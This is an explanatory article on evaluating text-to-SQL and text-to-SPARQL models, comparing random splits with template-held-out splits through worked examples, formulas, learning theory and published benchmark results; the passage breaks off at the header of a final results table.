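# Generalisation to unseen query templates: what template-held-out splits show that random splits hide

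## Query templates and two ways of dividing a dataset

Query generation turns a question in ordinary language into a formal query that a computer can run on stored data. Researchers train models for this task on pairs of questions and queries. In many datasets, the pairs reuse a limited set of query patterns, called templates, with different names, numbers and dates filled in. A test question can therefore be new even though its template appeared in training.

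Holding out query templates lowers accuracy far more in some tests than in others. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) tested a neural model on questions about university courses. It wrote 70% of the queries exactly right under the usual split, but less than 1% when the training data excluded every template in the test set. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) made the same kind of change with questions about US geography. The accuracy of T5-Base, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters, fell only from 91.1% to 87.0%.

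### Databases, graphs and their query languages

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row is a record, each column an attribute, and the names of the tables and columns together form the schema. People query such databases in SQL (Structured Query Language). Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, illustrate the task with a table called Orders, whose columns include the customer's ID, the year and the amount of each order. The question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes:

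```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023
```

"How many" turns into `COUNT(*)`, and "in 2023" turns into the condition after `WHERE`.

A knowledge graph has no tables. It stores facts as triples, such as France – capital – Paris, where a relation links one entity to another entity or to a plain value like a date. Entities also belong to classes, such as country or city. These graphs can be very large: Freebase, the one that Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, used for their dataset, holds 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. The standard query language for graphs in the common RDF format is SPARQL. A SPARQL query is a triple with a gap in it, and a question mark names the gap:

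```
SELECT ?city WHERE { :France :capital ?city }
```

The colons abbreviate the long identifiers that real graphs use in place of plain names.

Dave and colleagues define the SQL version of the task as finding the most probable query $Q$ given a question $q$ and a schema $S$:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

A generative model approximates this by writing the query one token (a word, symbol or word fragment) at a time, choosing each token based on the question and the tokens already written. *Neural Machine Translating from Natural Language to SPARQL* (2019) treats the graph version the same way, as translation from English into SPARQL. This procedure can produce patterns that aren't in the training data. Researchers have to measure whether a trained model does so, and the measurement depends on how they divide the dataset.

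### Twelve questions, divided twice

A query template is a formal query with its specific names and values replaced by slots. Filling the slots produces an instance, which is one question with its query. A toy dataset over the Orders table has three templates and four instances of each. Its questions include "How many orders were placed in 2023?", "How many orders has customer 17 placed?" and "What was the largest order of 2023?" The last two columns of the table list the test instances under each division; all the others go to training.

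| Template | Values in the four instances | Random split: in test | Template-held-out split: in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by year: `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = NUMBER` | 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 | 2022 | 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 |
| Count by customer: `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE customer_id = NUMBER` | 5, 12, 17, 40 | 5, 40 | none |
| Largest by year: `SELECT MAX(amount) FROM Orders WHERE year = NUMBER` | 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 | 2021 | none |

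A random split assigns instances by chance. Here, the training set contains three questions that are identical to the test question about 2022 except for the year. A model can answer the test question by recognising the kind of question and putting 2022 in the slot. A random split would almost never prevent this, because only three of the 495 ways to draw four test instances from twelve withhold a whole template.

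A template-held-out split assigns each template, with all its instances, to either the training set or the test set. Here the template that counts the orders in a given year is unseen, because it appears only in the test set. The templates for the customer questions and the largest-order questions are seen. The training queries therefore include `COUNT(*)`, from the customer questions, and a condition on `year`, from the largest-order questions. The model has to combine the two to answer the test questions.

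The second division has several names in the literature. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, who proposed it for SQL, called it a query split. Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020) called it a program split in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. Other names are "sanitized split" and "unknown-template split".

### What counts as the same template

The same request can be written in SQL in many ways, so Finegan-Dollak and colleagues standardised the queries before extracting templates. They put columns, tables and conditions in alphabetical order and used consistent aliases (short names for tables). They also searched manually for equivalent queries with different SQL. In ATIS, a set of flight-booking questions, they found 141 groups of these, affecting 380 queries.

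Next they located the values. This was difficult because "american airlines" in a question appears in the query as AA and "2pm" as 1400, and the same word can name a city or an airport. They combined automatic matching with manual checks, and replaced each value with a variable that records its type. They grouped queries that were identical after this step, counted each group as one query, and assigned it with all its questions to training, development or test data.

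That rule masks values only. Under it the toy dataset has three templates. A stricter rule masks table and column names too, and then these two queries become the same:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE customer_id = 17
```

They still differ in the column when only values are masked, but masking names as well turns both into `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM TABLE WHERE COLUMN = NUMBER`. The division in the table above would then no longer be a template-held-out split, because the same template would appear on both sides. All eight counting queries would have to go on one side and the four `MAX` queries on the other. Masking the function as well would reduce the whole dataset to one template, `SELECT FUNCTION FROM TABLE WHERE COLUMN = NUMBER`, so no template-held-out split would be possible.

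The choice of what to mask changes the counts just as much in real datasets. GeoQuery, the US geography set, has 246 distinct queries when only values are masked, and 98 patterns when Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also mask table and column names. WikiSQL, a large set of questions about single Wikipedia tables, goes from 77,840 to 488. Most published SQL splits mask only values. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) masked table and column names as well, so that the test set would not contain training structures with different columns.

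Even when all names are masked, rules can differ on which queries share a template. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, applied two such rules to the same 20,489 SQL queries. Their "hard" templates keep track of which table in a join each column comes from, so a condition on the first table and the same condition on the second give different templates. Their "soft" templates replace every table, column and alias with the same word, "variable". The hard rule yields 6,699 templates and the soft rule 4,587. Li and colleagues did not merge equivalent queries first, so both counts include some templates that are different ways of writing the same request.

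Some work on SPARQL includes the question in the definition of a template. *Neural Machine Translation for Query Construction and Composition* (2018) defines a template as a question pattern paired with its query pattern, with placeholders for the entities in both. Two wordings of a question that share the same query can then count as separate templates, and withholding one would test whether a model handles paraphrase more than whether it can write a new query. Template counts and scores on unseen templates are hard to interpret without knowing the masking rule.

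### Scoring a nearly correct query

Suppose that a model trained on the template-held-out division above reads "How many orders were placed in 2023?" and writes

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE customer_id = 2023
```

Only the column is wrong. What the model gets for this depends on the metric.

**Exact match** is the share of outputs identical to the reference. Researchers differ in how strictly they compare queries. Oren and colleagues require the identical program; Gu and colleagues convert both queries to graphs and check whether the graphs are equivalent; Shaw and colleagues, on the Spider dataset, ignore the values. Strict versions can reject correct queries. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues give the example of a question about the most populous state bordering Pennsylvania. Exact match marked the model's query wrong because it found the maximum population and then selected the state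 that had it, while the reference query sorted the states by population and kept the top one.

**Execution accuracy** is the share of generated queries that return the correct answer when run. It accepts both Pennsylvania queries. It rejects the faulty Orders query unless customer 2023 placed as many orders as the shop received in 2023. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) lists false positives of this kind among the metric's limitations. They are more likely when answers are small numbers or empty lists. The metric also gives no partial credit. *SQLMorph* (2026) criticises it for scoring a query that misses one boundary condition no better than one that returns irrelevant rows.

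The **executable rate** is the share of queries that run without error, whatever they return. The faulty query counts as executable because the column exists and can hold a number. Some papers call this rate "execution accuracy", which can seriously mislead readers. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) uses the name this way and reports the comparison of answers separately, as exact match. For the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, before any training on the paper's task, the executable rate is 50% and exact match is 7%.

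**BLEU**, a metric from machine translation, scores the overlap of short token sequences between output and reference from 0 to 100. If `COUNT(*)` counts as four tokens, both queries have eleven. They share 10 of 11 single tokens, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 5 of 8 runs of four. The geometric mean of those fractions is 0.74, so the BLEU score is 74. (BLEU also penalises outputs shorter than the reference, which does not apply here.)

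One wrong query can score 0, 100 or 74, depending on the metric. The template gap, a model's score on seen templates minus its score on unseen ones, therefore needs the same metric on both sides. The same outputs on unseen templates can have a near-zero exact match and a high BLEU score. Oren and colleagues report the gap as a proportion, $1 - \mathrm{EM}_{\text{program}} / \mathrm{EM}_{\text{iid}}$, where EM is exact match under each split. If exact match falls from 80% to 20%, the template gap is 60 points and the relative gap is 75%.

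### New values, new combinations, new atoms

A question can be unfamiliar in different ways. Atoms are the smallest parts of a query, such as an operator, table, column or relation. Gu and colleagues use a similar idea, schema items, to sort questions about knowledge graphs into three levels. Schema items are relations, classes and functions, but not entities or plain values. They write $S_q$ for the schema items in a question's query and $S_{\text{train}}$ for all those in the training data. The examples below assume that all three Orders templates are in training.

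| What is new | Example question | Level | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value in a known template | How many orders were placed in 2019? | i.i.d. | $S_q \subset S_{\text{train}}$, and questions follow the training distribution |
| A combination of known atoms | What was customer 17's largest order? | Compositional | $S_q \subset S_{\text{train}}$, but the query's logical form is not in training |
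| An atom | What was the smallest order of 2023? | Zero-shot | Some item in $S_q$ is not in $S_{\text{train}}$ |

A random split gives independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data. A query for a customer's largest order needs `MAX(amount)` and a condition on `customer_id`, which both appear in training but never in the same query. A query for the customer's smallest order needs `MIN`, which does not appear in training at all.

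The rows match the levels closely but not perfectly, partly because new values are not always easy. In *A Copy Mechanism for Handling Knowledge Base Elements*, Hirigoyen, Zouaq and Reyd (2022) found that models translating English into SPARQL could not handle entities, classes or properties absent from training, so they let their models copy these elements from the question instead of generating them. For a model that cannot copy, a new name in a familiar template can be as hard as a new relation.

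Template-held-out splits can mix the compositional and zero-shot levels. Withholding count by year from the toy dataset leaves every atom in training, but withholding largest by year also removes `MAX` and `amount` from training. In Shaw and colleagues' template splits, 0.9% of GeoQuery test questions and 30.3% of Spider test questions contain at least one unseen atom. Gu and colleagues deliberately separated the levels in GrailQA, their dataset of 64,331 questions. Half of its test questions come from subject areas absent from training, a quarter use new logical forms made only of known schema items, and a quarter follow the training distribution.

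## Why a random split cannot detect template reuse

On a random split, a model that memorises templates can score nearly as well as one that has learned to build queries from atoms, because very few test questions need a template the model hasn't seen.

### How often a whole template lands in the test set

Suppose a random split sends each instance to training with probability 0.8 and to the test set with probability 0.2. A template with $n$ instances is absent from training only if all $n$ land in the test set:

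$$\Pr(\text{template absent from training}) = 0.2^n$$

The score depends on how likely a test question is to have an unseen template. Suppose a random split puts 20% of questions in the test set, and a template has $n$ instances. If one instance is in the test set, the template is unseen only if the other $n-1$ are too, which has probability $0.2^{n-1}$.

| Instances of the template | Chance that the template is absent from training | Chance that a test question made from it has an unseen template |
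|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

Datasets that a program generates from templates lie far beyond the last row. Linjordet and Balog (2020), in *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, studied DBNQA, which contains 894,499 questions with SPARQL queries. DBNQA's creators extracted one template from each question they selected from two smaller datasets, of 5,000 and 517 questions. DBNQA therefore has at most 5,517 templates, with an average of at least 162 instances each. The chance that an 80% training sample misses a template with 162 instances is about $10^{-113}$.

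Queries that occur only once are the exception, since a one-off query in the test set always has an unseen template. If template $t$ has $n_t$ of the dataset's $N$ instances, the unseen share $u$ of the test set is roughly

$$u \approx \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\, 0.2^{\,n_t - 1}$$

If a dataset of 10,000 instances has 100 one-off queries and 99 templates of 100 instances each, $u$ is 1%. Other collections are less repetitive. In the SQL queries that Li and colleagues sorted, each "hard" template has only three queries on average, so a random split of these queries would give $u$ of at least about 4%, and much more if many templates occur only once.

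### One average over two scores

Exact match and execution accuracy are averages over test questions, so the score on a random split is a mixture:

$$A_{\text{random}} = (1-u)\,A_{\text{seen}} + u\,A_{\text{unseen}}$$

Take $u$ = 1% and a model that gets 90% of questions right on seen templates and 2% on unseen ones. Its score on the random split is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.89. On a template-held-out split, where $u$ is 100%, it is 0.02. (This assumes that the model does equally badly on unseen templates under both splits. The two training sets differ, so in practice the figures won't match exactly.)

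Now take a second model that gets 90% right on both kinds of template, and so scores 0.90 on the random split. The first model, which fails completely on new templates, scores less than one percentage point lower. On a test set of 1,000 questions, the standard error is also about one point. A researcher could score the unseen templates in the random test set separately, but there would be only about ten such questions, nearly all of them one-off queries that may not resemble the rest.

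Drawing the random split again doesn't help. Linjordet and Balog divided DBNQA at random five times and trained three recurrent neural networks on each division. The best network averaged a BLEU score of 80.5 on the test sets, with a standard deviation below one point. Those are very stable results, yet the same architecture scored about 55 when they withheld templates. (BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so the mixture formula is only approximate for it.)

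### Lookup table or grammar

Training doesn't settle which kind of model results. Generative models learn by next-token prediction, which means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,\,Q)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(Q_t \mid q, Q_{<t})$$

over the training pairs of a question $q$ and a query $Q$, where $Q_t$ is the query's $t$-th token and $Q_{<t}$ the tokens before it. This loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to training queries. Two models that agree on those have the same loss, however much they differ on other questions.

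The Orders dataset with count by year withheld shows how this can happen. Its training set has two templates, count by customer and largest by year. One way to fit them is a lookup table:

- If the question contains "how many", write `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE customer_id =` and then the number.
- If it contains "largest", write `SELECT MAX(amount) FROM Orders WHERE year =` and then the number.

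The other way is a small grammar with a rule for each part of the question. "How many" gives `COUNT(*)`, "largest" gives `MAX(amount)`, "customer" gives a condition on `customer_id`, and a year gives a condition on `year`. Both solutions reproduce every training query and handle new customers and years. For "How many orders were placed in 2023?", the grammar gives the right query, but the lookup table gives `WHERE customer_id = 2023`. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a baseline that, like the table, can only pick a template from the training data and fill its slots.

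More data of the same kind would not separate the two. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) show why in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*. Let $f$ be the true function, and let $h$ equal $f$ on every input that the training distribution can produce and $f + c$ everywhere else. Then $h$ has zero training error even with infinite data, but it is wrong on every new combination. A model flexible enough to represent $h$ is therefore not guaranteed to learn $f$. They acknowledge that this proves a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a model's parameters during training) would reach it. Which solution a model reaches may depend partly on chance. In the experiments of *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), only some recurrent networks trained on the same tasks found a compositional solution. Their success depended on minor random factors, such as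 the order of the tasks, and not on the initial weights.

### What could favour the grammar

If training tends towards simple solutions, it should favour whichever solution needs fewer rules or entries. To cover every combination of 5 functions and 20 conditions, a grammar needs 25 rules and a table needs 100 entries. But to fit the training data, a table only needs entries for the templates that appear there. The two Orders templates need two entries in a table and four rules in a grammar, so the table is simpler here. A preference for simplicity favours the grammar only when the training set has many different templates.

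Variety of templates should therefore matter more than the number of instances, because filling the same template again adds no new structure. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) found a similar pattern with small Transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on artificial datasets. The models handled new structures better when the training data had more ways of building a type of phrase.

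Pretraining can also help. A pretrained model may have better representations of words and operators, which makes the grammar easier to learn. It may also have been trained on a lot of SQL, including `COUNT(*)` with conditions on a year, in which case the template is new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Moisio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pretrained models that had already been exposed to a structure handled new sentences using it without difficulty. The small drop that Shaw and colleagues measured for T5-Base fits either explanation.

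There is some direct evidence that networks can learn reusable parts. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers given either directly or through a variable. The networks used the same internal module for both, and they generalised to combinations of variables and numbers that weren't in training. They learned addition first, then variable assignment, and finally generalised to the harder unseen sequences.

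### When models can learn to compose

Several groups have worked out mathematically when training on some combinations leads to correct behaviour on others, but only for models much simpler than the ones that write SQL.

**Memorised combinations.** Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which predict by adding up weighted similarities between a new input and the training examples. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Under this assumption, they proved, the prediction is a sum of values for the components and the combinations of components that occurred in training. With two components $z_1$ and $z_2$:

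$$f(\text{seen pair}) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

$$f(\text{new pair}) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$$

The term $f_{12}$ acts as a lookup table. It can fit any training example, and for a new pair it is gone. Gradient descent spreads the weights over all three terms, so some of what the model has learned disappears along with $f_{12}$. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In a task where the model adds two hidden values, its outputs for new pairs are too small by a factor

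$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

$S$ measures how strongly the model represents each component on its own (at most ½), and $p$ is the number of values that are paired with every other value in training. For $S$ = 0.4, the factor is 0.67 when $p$ = 1 and 0.91 when $p$ = 5, so a more varied training set removes most of the shortfall from 1. As random networks get deeper, $S$ tends to zero and only the lookup table remains.

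The second failure Lippl and Stachenfeld describe is more drastic. It arose in a task where a single component was enough to predict two thirds of the training answers. Models that relied on this shortcut got every new combination wrong, and image networks trained on a version of the task also did worse than chance. The Orders split has an even stronger shortcut, because "how many" goes with `customer_id` in every training instance.

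The theory covers inputs with a fixed number of components, a single number as output, and internal features that stay fixed during training. Query generators read and write sequences of varying length, and their features change as they learn. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models. Both kinds of failure are plausible in query generation, but the formula for $m$ does not predict how large a template gap will be.

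Ahuja and Mansouri proved that several architectures, including a simplified transformer, can generalise to unseen combinations of tokens. They assume that the model can represent the true function exactly, that its output stage is a single layer or a similarly restricted function, and that training data is unlimited. For the transformer, training must also include every pair of token values at every pair of positions. Any model that minimises the training error is then correct on all other combinations of the same tokens.

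Template-held-out splits often violate the condition on pairs. For example, "how many" never appears together with a year in the Orders training set. The proof also assumes attention without softmax, the standard normalising step, and an output stage far less flexible than those of real models. For models without these restrictions, the $f + c$ construction applies again and the guarantee is lost.

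In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) combine $K$ out of $M$ modules to build on the order of $M^K$ tasks, and train a network on some of them. Every module has to appear in the training tasks, but not every pair of modules does. The training tasks must also have connected support, which means that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest. They prove that without connected support, different rules can produce exactly the same training data.

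The Orders split fails this second condition although all its atoms are in training. `COUNT(*)` occurs only with `customer_id`, and `MAX(amount)` only with `year`, so the data doesn't show whether "how many" or "customer" corresponds to `COUNT(*)`. Adding a template for the largest order by customer would link the two groups, because `customer_id` would then occur with both functions. A model could then learn what each phrase contributes without being trained on a count by year.

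A model can fail on an unseen template because the training data is ambiguous, and a better learner would not necessarily do better. This can happen even when every atom appears in training. Teaching the parts separately isn't enough either. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on single operations, such as one insertion into a list. The model got better at those but gained little or nothing on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on the sequences improved both. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, reach a similar conclusion in theory. They can guarantee recombination only where training included the local connections between modules that the new task needs.

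Redhardt and colleagues found that standard networks can generalise to new combinations of modules when the training tasks cover the modules well. They proved that a standard network can approximate their whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules, $M$, whereas memorising the tasks one by one takes exponential capacity. In experiments with 16 modules in groups of three, networks explained 95% to 100% of the variance on withheld combinations. Larger networks consistently did better when they had enough data, but performance dropped noticeably when some modules were rare in training.

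The proof shows that a good solution exists, but it is an open question whether gradient descent must find it. The experiments use synthetic functions, unlimited samples and unambiguous task descriptions. Users' questions are often ambiguous, and nobody knows the full set of "modules" behind them, so the coverage conditions are hard to check on a real dataset. Larger models don't always do better on new combinations. In the visual puzzles of *COGITAO* (2025), increasing model size from 1 million to 25 million parameters made no noticeable difference to performance on them.

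Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied how far a learner can generalise by substitution alone. In their main task the answer is $f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are random tables. If two pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ gave the same answers in at least $k$ shared contexts, the learner may swap one for the other. The learner's coverage is the set of inputs it can reach from the training data by such swaps.

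Chang and colleagues proved that, with $n$ possible tokens, covering all combinations of known parts takes on the order of $n^{2.5 - 0.5/k}$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors. They measured an exponent of 2.26 in GPT-2 models, so doubling the vocabulary requires nearly five times as much data. The exponent stayed the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy also varied among combinations whose parts had all occurred in training. Those with little supporting evidence improved late, even after long training. Accuracy stayed at chance for combinations outside the coverage.

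Any learner was bound to fail outside the coverage here, because an entry in a random table can't be guessed. Chang and colleagues chose random tables to exclude every other way of generalising. Real questions contain more clues. A column called `year` resembles the word in the question, and SQL conditions work the same way after `COUNT(*)` as after `MAX(amount)`. The exponents Chang and colleagues report are best read as showing how hard learning is without such clues.

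*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reproducing the two kinds of split. The researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions, such as sorting a string or extracting its vowels, and to output only the final result. Accuracy was 90% to 100% on new strings with function sequences seen in training, which is what a random split would test. It fell to near zero on new sequences once the researchers removed those that did the same thing as a training sequence. With those included, the models appeared to generalise.

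SQL also has such equivalents, such as the two correct queries for the Pennsylvania question. If one form is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can write the form it was trained on and still get full execution accuracy. A template-held-out split that doesn't merge equivalent queries can therefore overstate transfer. The near-zero result may not apply to query generation, because those transformers had to perform the operations internally, while a query generator only has to write them for the database to execute.

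### When the random split measures the right thing

A random split is still suitable for some purposes. Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and neural networks generalise well when they do, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes. An internal tool that answers forty standard questions about sales, with different dates and regions, meets this assumption. Its users need the right values in known templates, so memorising the templates is good enough and a score on unseen templates would be irrelevant.

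The mixture formula covers this case as well. If a share $v$ of users' questions needs unseen templates, the expected score in use is

$$A_{\text{use}} = (1-v)\,A_{\text{seen}} + v\,A_{\text{unseen}}$$

For the model with scores of 0.90 and 0.02, this gives 0.90 when $v$ is zero, 0.81 when it is 10% and 0.46 when it is 50%. The random split is accurate when $v$ is close to $u$. A template-held-out split corresponds to $v$ at 100%, which is far too pessimistic for most systems.

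Another objection is that withholding structures can be unfair to the model. Moisio and colleagues discuss a definition, proposed by Geiger and colleagues in 2019, under which a test is fair only if a learner that memorises how each function treats each kind of argument could pass it using the training data. Many tests with new structures fail that standard. Moisio and colleagues think the standard is too strict, because a test that fails it can still be a reasonable way to assess a model. Still, the ambiguous Orders split gives the objection some force. A low score on that split is a real warning about how the system will behave, but weak evidence about what the architecture could learn from better data.

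Linjordet and Balog describe their random and template-held-out splits as two extremes and ask whether there is a reliable middle ground. The formula is a reason to report $A_{\text{seen}}$ and $A_{\text{unseen}}$ separately. Anyone with an estimate of $v$ can then calculate the score to expect in use, which they could not do from the random-split average alone.

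## Text-to-SQL datasets divided both ways

Several groups have split a text-to-SQL dataset both by question and by template, then trained the same model on each split. The database, schema and question writers stay the same, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of unseen templates. The results range from a complete loss of accuracy to a drop of four points.

### Eight datasets and a lookup baseline

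Finegan-Dollak and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons on eight datasets, each about a single database. Four are ATIS (flights), GeoQuery (US geography), Scholar (academic publications) and Restaurants. Another three, Academic, IMDB and Yelp, come from database researchers and have only 128 to 196 questions each. Finegan-Dollak's team built the eighth, Advising, by gathering questions that students ask about courses, collecting paraphrases, and swapping in random course names, departments and instructors. For example, "For next semester, who is teaching EECS 123?" can reappear as "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" With values masked, Advising's 4,570 questions map to only 211 distinct SQL queries.

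The question split treats each question-query pair as a separate item, so it works like a random split. For ATIS, GeoQuery and Scholar, it keeps the divisions already in common use. The query split holds out whole templates, which are formed by masking only the values in each query. The four smallest datasets use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn.

They trained five recurrent neural networks, a kind that preceded today's pretrained language models. The basic one reads the question and writes the query token by token. The second adds attention, which lets it weigh the question's words again at each step. The copying model also has a special output token. Whenever that token is the most probable, the program replaces it with the question word that has the most attention, which is how a surname or course number gets into the query. The other two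 came from earlier papers. Dong and Lapata's network writes the query as a tree, and Iyer and colleagues' network adds automatically generated paraphrases to its training data.

For comparison they built the template lookup baseline, which cannot compose a query at all. It works in three steps:

1. Before training, a program extracts a template from every training query, with a slot for each value that the question mentions.
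2. A recurrent network reads the question in both directions and labels each word, either as irrelevant or as the filler of a slot such as `city1`.
3. A small second network takes the first network's states at the two ends of the question and picks one of the stored templates. The labelled words go into its slots.

The system does not force the labels to fit the chosen template. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also computed an upper limit on its score, which assumes that it always picks the right stored template and fills every slot correctly.

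### From 70% to almost nothing

The table gives exact match on queries, in percent. The last column gives the best score among the five neural networks on each dataset. The lookup baseline necessarily scores 0 on every query split.

| Dataset | Distinct queries | Questions per query | Lookup baseline, question split | Lookup ceiling, question split | Copying model, question split | Copying model, query split | Best network, query split |
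|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 211 | 21.7 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| ATIS | 947 | 5.6 | 46 | 69 | 51 | 32 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 246 | 3.6 | 57 | 78 | 71 | 20 | 40 |
| Restaurants | 23 | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 11 |
| Scholar | 193 | 4.2 | 52 | 84 | 59 | 5 | 6 |
| Academic | 185 | 1.1 | 0 | 11 | 81 | 74 | 74 |
| IMDB | 89 | 1.5 | 0 | 47 | 26 | 9 | 9 |
| Yelp | 110 | 1.2 | 1 | 25 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

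On Advising's question split, the lookup baseline beats the copying model by ten points. A model could therefore score 70% on this split without being able to compose queries. The copying model's results on the query split suggest that it had almost no such ability. It got 5 of 705 queries right there, and nearly all its wrong answers used templates from the training data.

Some question splits also contain unseen templates. The ceiling column shows that perfect lookup would score 69% on ATIS, so about 31% of the test questions in its question split have a template that is absent from training. This share is $u$ in the mixture formula, and because of it, subtracting the query-split score from the question-split score understates the template gap. Solving the formula for $A_{\text{seen}}$, with the query-split score as $A_{\text{unseen}}$, gives the copying model about 60% on seen templates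 in ATIS, 85% in GeoQuery and 69% in Scholar. The template gaps are then about 28, 65 and 64 points, compared with 19, 51 and 54 from plain subtraction.

Part of the failure came from handling names and values. In a second set of runs, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues replaced every value in the questions and queries with a typed variable, so the models no longer had to identify which words were names. The attention model's query-split score rose from 2% to 32% on Restaurants and from 3% to 17% on IMDB. On Advising, the same change raised its question-split score from 29% to 88% but left its query-split score at 0%.

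### Why Academic is different

On Academic, the copying model drops only seven points, from 81% on the question split to 74% on the template-held-out split. The dataset has 185 distinct queries for 196 questions, so even the question split leaves most test templates out of training. A system that could only reuse training templates, but always chose the right one, would score 11% on the question split. Both of the copying model's scores therefore mainly measure performance on unseen templates.

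This explains why the two scores are close, but not why they are high. IMDB and Yelp have almost as few questions per query, and the copying model does badly on both splits of each. Their small size doesn't explain the poor results, since Restaurants is also small and the models do well on its question split.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions in Academic explains the result. Every question begins with "return me", followed by the requested field and then any constraints, as in "return me the papers by" a given author. Each phrase matches one piece of the query. They did not test this explanation, but the dataset's origin supports it. Its creators enumerated every query that a publication-search page could express and wrote a sentence for each. A dataset built this way should cover the combinations of fields and constraints evenly, which is close to the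 conditions under which theory predicts that models can learn composition.

The number of templates alone does not predict accuracy on the query split. Academic, Scholar and Advising have similar numbers of distinct queries (185, 193 and 211), but the copying model scores 74%, 5% and 0% on their query splits. Only Restaurants, with 23 distinct queries, has so few templates that failure was to be expected.

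Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tested whether repetition might explain the poor accuracy on the query split, since a model trained on twenty paraphrases of one query has little need to learn how that query is composed. They kept just one question per query in Advising, ATIS, GeoQuery and Restaurants, and accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell. Removing paraphrases is therefore not enough to fix the problem. However, the test also cut the training data drastically (Advising went from thousands of questions to at most 211) and added no new templates, so it doesn't show what effect a larger variety of templates would have had.

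The effect of withholding queries also depends on the query language. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained an earlier parser by Jia and Liang on versions of ATIS and GeoQuery that use logical forms, an older notation for meaning, instead of SQL. Withholding queries had only a limited effect on these versions. The researchers found that logical forms follow the wording of the question more closely than SQL does. For example, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms. In ATIS, the logical form changes if the user says the word "flights". The researchers argue that following the wording closely makes the queries more compositional and so easier to learn in parts.

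Another, less favourable explanation is that some "unseen" templates may have near-duplicates in the training set, because two logical forms of the same request count as two templates.

### Pretrained models

Oren and colleagues repeated the comparison on ATIS, GeoQuery, Advising and Scholar, after removing duplicate pairs and matching the two splits in size. Their baseline, a recurrent network with attention, had a relative gap of 84.6%. Adding pretrained word representations and changing the attention mechanism reduced the gap to 62.2%. A model that scores 80% on the random split would score about 12% on new templates with the first gap and about 30% with the second. Their use of pretraining was limited, since they did not adjust BERT's weights on the SQL data.

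Three groups published fuller tests. *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization* (Herzig and Berant, 2020) split GeoQuery's 880 examples by template. *Compositional Generalisation with Structured Reordering and Fertility Layers* (2022) lists scores from the same setup, including one for BART-base, a pretrained model that generates text. Shaw and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of T5 on their own template splits of GeoQuery and Spider. Spider normally tests models on databases not seen in training, so they kept 51 databases with more than 50 examples each and used the same ones for training and testing.

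In *CSS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a Chinese medical dataset mainly to test how models handle new databases from the same field. They wrote 434 templates for two hospital and insurance databases, filled each with ten sets of values, and paid annotators to reword all 4,340 questions. They also split these questions 80/10/10 in two ways, at random and by template. Because each template has ten questions, nearly every template in the random test set also appears in training, so the random split cleanly measures accuracy on seen templates. Of the systems they tested, RATSQL and LGESQL use a pretrained encoder and build the query as a syntax tree, while PICARD writes it token by token and rejects tokens that would make it invalid.

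| Source | Dataset and query language | Model | Random split | Template split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
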